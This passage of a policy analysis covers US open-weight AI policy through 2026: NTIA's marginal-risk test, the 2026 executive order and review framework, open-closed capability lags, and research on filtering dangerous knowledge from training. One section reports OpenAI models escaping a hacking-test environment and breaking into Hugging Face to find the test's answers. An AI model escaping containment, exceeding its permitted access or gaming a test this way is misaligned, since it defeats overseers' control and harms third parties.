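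If the best Chinese models were no longer available, the most effective argument against restricting American releases would also lose its force. Since R1, defenders of openness have been able to answer that Chinese models would stay online whatever Washington did. Without those models, an American limit would not send users to a Chinese competitor of the same quality. The leakage worry of 2024 would return, since Chinese labs could still learn from American weights while publishing nothing comparable. An administration that supported open models only because of China might then lose interest in them. But the arguments from price, choice and control over data would become stronger, because American businesses would have fewer open models to choose from and closed labs would have less reason to keep their prices down.

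## The position that government should monitor risk before restricting release

If the Trump administration supports open models mainly because of China, that support could end when the rivalry changes. Officials have not said what level of risk would end it. NTIA tried to settle that question in 2024 by proposing that the government leave open weights unrestricted at first, monitor specific dangers, and consider restrictions only if the evidence crossed thresholds chosen in advance. Trump's officials have kept much of the monitoring but have not tied it to any decision about open weights.

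### What counts as marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out the test that NTIA later relied on. It defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which these models "increase societal risk by intentional misuse beyond closed foundation ...".

The comparison matters because criminals can use a model without committing more crimes than they would have without it. Suppose fraudsters commit 1,000 frauds a year with ordinary software, and 1,050 once a new model's weights are public. The marginal risk is the extra 50 frauds, even if the fraudsters used the model in 400 of the 1,050.

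To measure it, Kapoor and colleagues proposed working through six points for each kind of misuse:

- the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
- the risk that exists without open models;
- the defences that exist already;
- the evidence that open models add to the risk;
- how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
- the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

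They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They said those six were insufficient to show that open models had made misuse worse, but did not call them wrong.

The method gave different results for different dangers. Attackers already had free tools for finding software flaws automatically, and defenders could run the same tools first. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this, so they judged the marginal risk low. The marginal risk was already considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made them with Photoshop, but an open image model lets someone without skill produce them on a laptop or phone, and the developer cannot enforce any safeguards.

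When Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the risk from hacking was low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved greatly since February 2024, so the estimate needs redoing.

NTIA adopted the concept five months later. It applied the test to benefits as well as risks and did not limit it to deliberate misuse. NTIA counted an effect as marginal only if it met three conditions:

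- it is larger for models with public weights than for comparable closed models;
- it is larger than the effect of other technology, such as search engines, and of smaller AI models;
- it goes beyond what weights already in circulation make possible.

The condition about existing weights applies mainly to decisions on whether to restrict new weights. It makes sense for a single decision, because blocking a model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one, but it can mislead over many decisions. Ten releases that each increase an attacker's capability by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6, though no single release would look alarming. NTIA recognized part of this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, but it did not explain how to add up a series of small increases.

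The same condition gives foreign developers some influence over American policy. Once a Chinese company has published a capable model, an equally capable American model adds little risk by this measure, even if both are dangerous.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence first. For each danger, the government would keep a file with indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. Much of the evidence would come from closed models, because NTIA expected open ones to behave similarly "within months or years". It therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of the closed models that were ahead of open ones, and to require audits where it had the authority. It also wanted officials to decide which models needed testing before developers published the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible.

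The second step was to compare the evidence with the thresholds. NTIA asked officials to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one. Restrictions work best during that interval, because nobody can reliably withdraw an ability once an open model has it. NTIA thought the computing power used in training could help identify models for closer study, but that officials should also consider factors such as training data, performance on particular tasks and number of users.

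The third step was to act, but only where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. At the extreme, the government could forbid any public access to a model, even through an API. It could also allow access only through a hosted service, or tell download sites not to carry certain weights. NTIA wrote that such limits "should require significant evidence of risk". It noted that the limits would depend on other countries' cooperation, and that some commenters thought the First Amendment protected the publication of weights.

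The government could also leave the model unrestricted and take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters. NTIA illustrated the choice with an imaginary case in which a model helps someone build a weapon, varying the qualifications that person would need and how hard the materials are to get. The possible measures are restricting models, restricting materials, and tightening security on the fine-tuning of closed models.

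| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
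| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

NTIA meant its 16-cell grid as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to experts on each danger, but the grid is still a useful guide to the agency's thinking. Restricting models is the only option in just two cells, where the law already controls the materials closely. In the other 14, officials could do nothing or choose a measure that did not restrict open weights.

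### Why supporters of openness and of safety could both accept it

The scheme gave supporters of openness the freedom to publish, which they wanted most, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict a model. Showing that an open model could explain how a pathogen spreads was no longer enough if a library book could explain it too. This helps explain the idea's appeal in the open-source world. The 2024 paper had 25 co-authors, including academics and people from Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative.

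Under this position, the government would look for danger, hire experts and keep the power to intervene, so people worried about misuse could accept open release in 2024 without accepting it for every future model. According to NTIA, commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right test.

NTIA made much of this agreement possible by postponing the hardest decisions. People who thought restrictions would be necessary within a year and people who thought they would never be necessary could both support thresholds that had no numbers yet. NTIA also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. The compromise therefore depended on later officials building that capacity and setting the thresholds.

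### Evidence that comes after release

The main objection to monitoring is that it may produce evidence of danger too late to be useful. NTIA acknowledged this in its report. Most researchers study models that are already public, and their results help relatively little in judging future ones. Unless research methods improved, NTIA wrote, evidence that would justify restricting weights "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

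Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) made the objection more forcefully in *Beyond the Binary*, a week after the Action Plan. They argued that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far was not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. They instead proposed tiers of access, in which developers would open a model further only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks. The most worrying models would stay restricted.

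This reverses NTIA's burden of proof, but no developer can show that nobody will ever find a harmful use for a model, only that it fails particular tests. Officials who demanded very strong assurance could block models that would have done far more good than harm. NTIA also worried that a ban would cut off the research needed to judge the risk. Kapoor and colleagues had similarly admitted that their own method does not weigh benefits against risks, account for what is lost when a model is not released, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

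NTIA's best answer was to use closed models as an early warning, so that officials could learn of a dangerous capability before open models had it. This works only if someone tests the closed models promptly, open models stay far enough behind, and the government has already decided what result would make it act.

### What Trump's officials kept in 2025

The Biden administration used similar reasoning again in its January 2025 export rule. The rule required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. Licensing exports of those closed models would achieve little, because foreign buyers could download a better model for free.

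The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule ranked friendly countries, but not to the exemption. Open weights therefore remained as unrestricted as before. The withdrawal did remove the official judgement that the benefits of publication currently outweighed the risks, and a natural occasion for the department to reconsider it.

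The US AI Safety Institute survived with a different purpose. In 2024 NTIA had expected it to test leading models before and after release, which would help officials predict what open models could soon do. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as cover for regulation. But CAISI continued to make voluntary testing agreements with developers and to study whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also began evaluating foreign models, including Chinese open-weight ones.

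The Action Plan gave CAISI much of the work that NTIA had wanted done. In AGORA's copy of the Plan, the centre is to test frontier models for national-security risks together with their developers, keep its tests up to date, and recruit leading researchers. The Plan also adapts NTIA's idea of an early warning. NTIA treated closed models as an early sign of what open models would do, whereas the Plan describes risks in American models as "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

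The Plan does not connect these tests to its passage on open models. If CAISI found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the Plan would not require anyone to reconsider publishing the weights, and the developer would still decide whether to release them. Officials thus kept collecting evidence and retained some of the expertise needed to evaluate it, but set no public threshold at which the findings would affect an open release.

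The AI Action Plan kept some measures that act on a danger outside the model. It would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on promises. The requirement is close to the "restrict materials" option in NTIA's grid, and it works whether the buyer got advice from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

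### The order and framework of 2026

The administration changed course on frontier models in the spring of 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed the change to models that could find software flaws extremely quickly, beginning with Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public over safety concerns. By early May, the White House was preparing to review the most powerful models before release.

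President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which they help the government choose.

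Participation is voluntary. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. The order has a threshold, as NTIA had recommended, but the threshold is secret. A model that crosses it becomes eligible for early review but faces no restriction under the order.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials added that distinction in the detailed framework, which they showed to companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on people briefed at the meetings, a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. Nothing in the framework is meant to restrict open models after their release. During the review of a covered model, the developer would keep it in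 a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit employees' access.

The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open models later. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

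The White House did not explain the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two reasons. A safety review may seem pointless when anyone can remove a model's safeguards, and officials may have wanted to encourage more American open models. The second is more plausible because National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office ran the August meeting, had recently said the administration was "extremely interested" in building American open-source AI and getting the world to adopt it.

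Removable safeguards are a poor reason to exempt open models from the review. The tests in the order measure what a model can do, and an open model keeps those abilities even if its safeguards are removed. If anything, the tests matter more for open models, because the developer of a closed model can fix a mistake after release. A practical explanation for the exemption is that open models in August still trailed the best closed ones, so few American open models would have qualified for review. The exemption would then have little effect for now, but it would be harder to defend if the gap closed.

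Critics also objected that the exemption would help China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that it could boost Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and thought the administration feared a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But American open models get the same exemption. A voluntary scheme also could not have made Moonshot or Alibaba take part, and Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said it was "never going to be the right tool" for their models.

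The secrecy is harder to justify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify its tests, but he told Mitchell there was no good reason to hide how the programme works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, and Fortune (2026) reported complaints from smaller labs. A developer who has not read the framework cannot know whether an open release really falls outside it. Even those who had seen it were unsure what it covered. In September, one person told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

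Some observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* ("White House calls AI giants to a closed-door meeting: is the US framework for regulating AI models settled?"; 高, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, thought a company could not really refuse once the White House had decided its model was a security risk. Events in June support their doubts. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its GPT-5.6 models only to partners that officials had approved individually.

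Those interventions show that the administration will restrict access to a model it considers dangerous, but both involved closed models, whose developers could shut off access or grant it gradually. If the models had been open-weight, officials would have had to act before release, and the framework does not restrict open models at that stage.

### How much warning the lag gives

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, which NTIA had wanted the American government to track. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

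AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. That gives the lower figure of four months. The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

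The calendar lag can also be expressed as a difference in ability. AISI measures hacking skill partly by time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the longest tasks a model can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model L months behind on that trend has a time horizon 2^(−L/4.7) times the leader's.

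| Lag behind the best closed models | Open model's time horizon, as a share of the leader's | When the leader can do a ten-hour task, the open model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 5.5 hours |
| 7 months | 36% | 3.6 hours |
| 10 months | 23% | 2.3 hours |

These figures are rough because progress isn't perfectly smooth and AISI did not measure the lag this way. But they show that an open model can be several months behind and still do much of what the leading model can.

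In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the models that alarmed Washington. If the lag held, open models would match them between August and November. Trump signed his order in June, and officials presented the framework, a voluntary process for closed models, in August. The government therefore took about four months to prepare it, which was all of the warning time at the lower estimate.

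The Biden administration would not have done better at its usual speed. NTIA had nine months to write its 2024 report, two months longer than the upper estimate. Four to seven months may be enough for a government that already has tests, thresholds and legal authority, but it is too short for one that starts a consultation when the dangerous model appears. Events have therefore strengthened NTIA's case for setting thresholds early, but the government has still not published any for open weights.

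If developers of closed models let the government test their models a month before release, officials get five to eight months of warning instead of four to seven. The August framework therefore helps officials anticipate what open models may soon be able to do, even though it exempts those models.

AISI warned against treating the lag as a forecast. Its results do not show whether open developers can repeat April's jumps, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not done so in July. The true lag could also be shorter than measured, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. The estimate also applies only to hacking. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Epoch AI that found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

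A more basic problem with relying on the lag is that it exists partly because the leading American companies choose to keep their best models closed. If one of them published its best model as soon as it was ready, the government would get no warning from earlier closed models. The lag is a good guide to when the abilities of today's closed models will spread, but it cannot replace testing an open model before its release.

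### Testing every capable model

In July 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Alignment risks come from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wrote in his post for Anthropic that whether open models are more dangerous "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

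Amodei's proposal is closer to NTIA's scheme than the August framework is. NTIA also wanted pre-release tests for some open models, and it opposed treating open models more strictly than closed ones that posed similar risks. The two differ mainly in timing. NTIA would have let developers publish while it gathered evidence and chose thresholds, whereas Amodei would make the most capable developers produce evidence before release, which answers the objection that proof comes too late.

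A fair test would have to differ for open models. A closed model can pass because its developer blocks dangerous requests and bans people who keep making them. For an open model, testers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and perhaps train the model further for a harmful purpose. Two models with the same abilities could therefore get different results, and supporters of openness might see that as effectively a ban on open models. Amodei points to research on building models in modules, which might make open weights safer, but a developer could not count on passing the test today.

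Anthropic also reportedly supports giving the government power to block high-risk models. Google preferred an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary audits.

Foreign developers would be the hardest to include in testing. Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. Without that cooperation, a mandatory American test would delay American open models while Chinese ones stayed available. This objection is strongest when a Chinese model of equal ability is already public, and much weaker when an American model would be the first with its abilities, because releasing it would create the danger.

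By early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give some of these ideas legal force: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

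The bills' effect on open weights depends on how each defines a covered model and a release. A power to block models would supply the authority that NTIA left to Congress or existing law, but for open weights it would have to apply before publication. Schiff's approval requirement best meets that condition, and it would depart most sharply from the Action Plan's view that release is up to the developer. Liability would be hardest on open developers if it extended to altered copies, because developers cannot see or stop what other people do with the weights.

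Even if one of the proposals passed, delay would be a problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If open-weight models still trailed closed ones by four to seven months, people could by then download models as capable as the closed models released 11 to 14 months after the law passed.

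## The claim that open weights make AI safer

Some defenders of open weights make the bold claim that publishing a model is itself a safety measure, whereas proposals to monitor or test open-weight models treat publication as a possible danger. If a new model turns out to be good at hacking, someone who favours monitoring will ask whether the developer should keep the weights private, while someone who thinks openness protects people will want security teams to have the model as soon as possible.

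Supporters of the claim give three reasons. Outsiders who can examine a model will find faults that its developer missed. People who defend computer systems can use tools as good as the attackers'. And when many organisations run their own models, a breach or breakdown at one company does less damage.

### How the claim left federal policy and came back

In 2024 NTIA listed scrutiny and better tools for defenders among the public-safety benefits of open weights. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, had helped outsiders do research on training with human feedback, a technique OpenAI had introduced. Companies could also design safeguards for a particular use. For example, a firm building a therapy chatbot could filter out harmful mental-health advice that the developer of a general-purpose model might never think of.

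NTIA reasoned that a model able to find flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for a system's owner. Security teams also need such models to imitate realistic attackers when they test their defences. But NTIA cautioned that many developers do their most effective defensive research in-house, that thorough testing requires more than the weights, and that open models might let some developers ignore good safety practice and start a "race to the bottom".

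| Reason | NTIA, July 2024 | Action Plan in AGORA's copy, July 2025 | Letter on Microsoft's site, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | More people can "examine and scrutinize models" | No claim | "A broad community" can "identify vulnerabilities" |
| Tools for defenders | "Parity of licit access" helps them imitate attackers | No claim | Defenders need "comparable capabilities" |
| No single point of failure | Not among the public-safety benefits | No claim | Closed models create "single points of failure" |

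The passage on open models in AGORA's copy of the Action Plan gives business, academic and geostrategic reasons for openness, but no safety reasons. The omission alone proves little, but the administration had dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name a month earlier, so safety arguments probably had little appeal to the Plan's writers.

Industry revived the argument a year later and took it further than NTIA had. The signatories of a letter that Microsoft published wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but offered no data on whether open models have prevented more harm than they caused. They based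 their case on the needs of defenders and a comparison with open-source software.

Within days, Nvidia and more than 100 other organisations founded an alliance to build open security tools. The announcement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example was a recent attack on Hugging Face.

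### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, is a first-hand account of an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, which spent a weekend inside the company's internal systems and reached some datasets and credentials. The security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. The closed models the team tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

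The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took this as support for open models. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that such models let a team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks argued instead that American developers should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Closed developers could follow that advice by loosening their safeguards, without publishing any weights.

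Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been running an internal test of hacking ability on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. METR, an AI research institute, later reviewed the incident and found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

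The incident supports the claim that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. Closed models did the damage, inside a company with a large security team, and a ban on open weights would not have prevented it.

Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights in particular, because a closed developer can vet security teams in advance and lift its restrictions for them. OpenAI has such a programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it.

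Under vetted access, an unvetted company may have to wait in the middle of an attack, and an approved one still sends its secrets to somebody else's servers. Open weights avoid both problems, which is a good reason for a security team to keep an open model ready. But an attacker can use GLM-5.2 just as freely, and one successful defence cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### Amodei's objection

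Dario Amodei replied to the letter in his July post for Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

His example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against the weapon would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccine development.

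Cybersecurity differs from biology because a program's owner can often repair a flaw within days of finding it and send the repair to users over the internet, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Cybersecurity also has many more defenders. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, so vetting them all would be very hard, but a developer could give a few hundred vaccine makers and public health laboratories access to a closed model. The case for publishing a model so that defenders can use it is therefore much weaker in biology. The letter did not mention biology, and its argument about defenders covered only cybersecurity.

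Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises the common reply that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless and good people can use it to defend themselves. Like the objection to mandatory testing, this reply is convincing only once a model of the same ability is public. It also works only if there is a defence that the model can help people build in time.

NVIDIA also replied that keeping weights closed does not stop determined attackers from finding powerful AI. The attack on Hugging Face makes that more plausible. But the developer of a closed model can block an account or change the model after discovering misuse, so the same capability is still more dangerous when the weights are public.

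Supporters of openness could also answer that governments should control dangerous biological materials, as the Action Plan would by checking orders for synthetic DNA. That would not refute Amodei, because it protects people by restricting something other than the model, and the letter's claim was that openness itself protects them. Amodei left open whether attackers would win, and wanted tests before release to settle the question.

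### Patches and downloaded copies

The letter's signatories wrote that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". When open-source software has a fault, someone can find the faulty lines of code and propose a correction. The maintainers check the correction and publish a new version, which users install.

Weights are harder to repair than source code. Testers can discover that a model gives dangerous answers, but they usually cannot identify which weights are responsible. Correcting the behaviour generally takes more training, which can introduce new faults. Releasing a corrected model also leaves every existing copy of the old one unchanged.

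Old copies of ordinary software survive too, and many people are slow to update. The more important difference is that some people who run open-weight models don't want the correction. A company whose model writes insecure code has good reason to install a better version, but someone who uses a model to plan attacks prefers the version that helps. Public scrutiny can therefore help a lot with faults that hurt the person running the model, but much less with abilities that hurt other people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

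In 2024, NTIA expected developers to use outside auditors' findings to improve a model's "next iteration", which would leave the version the auditors tested unchanged.

The argument about single points of failure has a similar weakness. Open models make a sudden general breakdown less likely, because a problem at a closed developer can affect all its customers at once, as the export controls on Anthropic's Fable did in June. But a closed developer can also correct its model for everyone at once. Nobody can do that for an open model running on thousands of private machines, so known faults stay in use for longer.

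Open and closed models can also share weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If an organisation keeps one of each as a precaution, the same attack could work on both.

The comparison with open-source software works best for the software around a model. An AI agent also depends on programs that check its identity, limit what it may do and record its actions. NVIDIA's alliance wants to build these in the open, where outsiders can inspect and patch them. One example of such surrounding software is Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face developed so that opening a model's file cannot run hidden code on the user's computer. These tools make AI safer for people who want to use it responsibly, but a criminal can leave them out.

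### Safeguards built in during training

A later patch will not reach every copy of a model, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights at release. Developers add most safeguards late in development, by training the model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge needed to answer those requests remains in the weights, so further training can bring it out again. Since 2025 several teams have tried to keep models from learning it.

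*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering training data. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The simplest filter searched for words from a list and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective filter used a small AI classifier to determine which suspicious documents to keep. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

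The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of four answers, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess and added a version in which the model did not see the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no decline.

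They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the rival methods. This matters because businesses often retrain open models for innocent reasons and could weaken a safeguard without noticing.

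O'Brien and colleagues also reported several limits:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of it, for example through a search tool.
- No combination of defences resisted every attack they tried.
- Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge and not for attitudes such as a willingness to be abusive.
- Adding false information about biology to the training data, which they had expected to help, did not.

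They admitted that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" for anyone already equipped to retrain a model, but thought getting good data would be the greater obstacle. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous set should be harder to assemble.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering gave less protection in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. The team trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data for some. Filtering mattered more in larger models. When predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models got only 36% of the usual improvement from greater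 size on viral proteins, but 99% on other proteins.

Further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all the lost ability, at modest cost even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering was "moderately effective" but that someone with the relevant data could undo it by retraining the model. O'Brien's team hoped that the need for missing data would hinder such retraining, but it is evidently less of an obstacle when the missing material is ordinary scientific data.

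Amodei pointed to another approach, modular training, as a possible way to make open weights safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the software company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, the virology module does most or all of the learning. The developer can later delete that module, and most of the model's knowledge of virology with it.

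The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. It also resisted malicious retraining about as well as filtering did, while a method that tries to make a finished model forget offered almost no resistance.

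One modular training run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of subjects, whereas filtering would take 16 separate runs. Modular training also did better than filtering when half of the training data was not labeled by subject. A developer could publish the version without the sensitive modules and give the full version only to vetted laboratories.

The researchers tested models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. Removal became more effective as the models grew, relative to a normal model of the same size, but the larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subject than the smaller ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge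 may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

All these models are far smaller than leading open ones such as Kimi K3. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) considers such methods promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the most advanced models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* is more cautious, arguing that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can at best make misuse expensive. That would still be worthwhile if it stopped people with little skill or money, but a government could not treat a filtered model as permanently harmless.

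The research gives some support to the argument that outside scrutiny makes AI safer. O'Brien's team published its models and code for others to study, and Maiwald's team built on an existing family of protein models. Outsiders with only chat access could not have done this work. However, the safeguards come from choices a developer makes before release, not from publishing the model.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model also conflicts with the argument about defenders. A model with no knowledge of hacking would have been little use to Hugging Face in July. The conflict is smaller in biology, since most users of a general model do not need advanced virology and the few who do could apply for access. The most sensible open release might therefore leave out dangerous biology and keep the cybersecurity knowledge, even though attackers will have it too. The July letter does not distinguish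 between the two fields.

### Hedlin's case for American leadership

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) combines the safety case for open weights with an argument about rivalry with China. The article appeared on 24 September, the day Xi Jinping arrived at the White House. Hedlin accepts that open-weight models carry special risks but thinks a ban would be a mistake because it would leave Chinese developers to supply the world's open models.

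Hedlin argues that the United States is in the best position to make open models safer because it leads in safety research and hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, which experiments like those of O'Brien and Roland need. American developers could then spread the new safety methods by releasing models that people want to use. He would also share the methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

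His second argument is that a common safety standard would be easier to negotiate if both countries published advanced open models, because it would impose similar duties on each. If only China published them, an American proposal to restrict them could look like a pretext for holding back a competitor. There is already some basis for agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the risks of open-weight models as an "area of mutual interest", because the models spread across borders and no single developer can control them.

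The part about negotiation is the stronger of the two. Safety methods can spread through published papers regardless of whose model is most popular, and Chinese developers would not have to adopt them. Better American models would protect ordinary users who switched to them, but a criminal would choose the least protected model available. Hedlin's plan would therefore do little against deliberate misuse without an agreement that included Chinese developers.

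Hedlin wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. He also wants agencies to prefer secure American open models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and suggests that closed labs sell open developers the right to train on the outputs of closed models. Payment on delivery would help developers recover the cost of training and give them a reason to make their models harder to misuse, which the market hardly rewards. None of the Action Plan's five measures for open models includes a safety condition.
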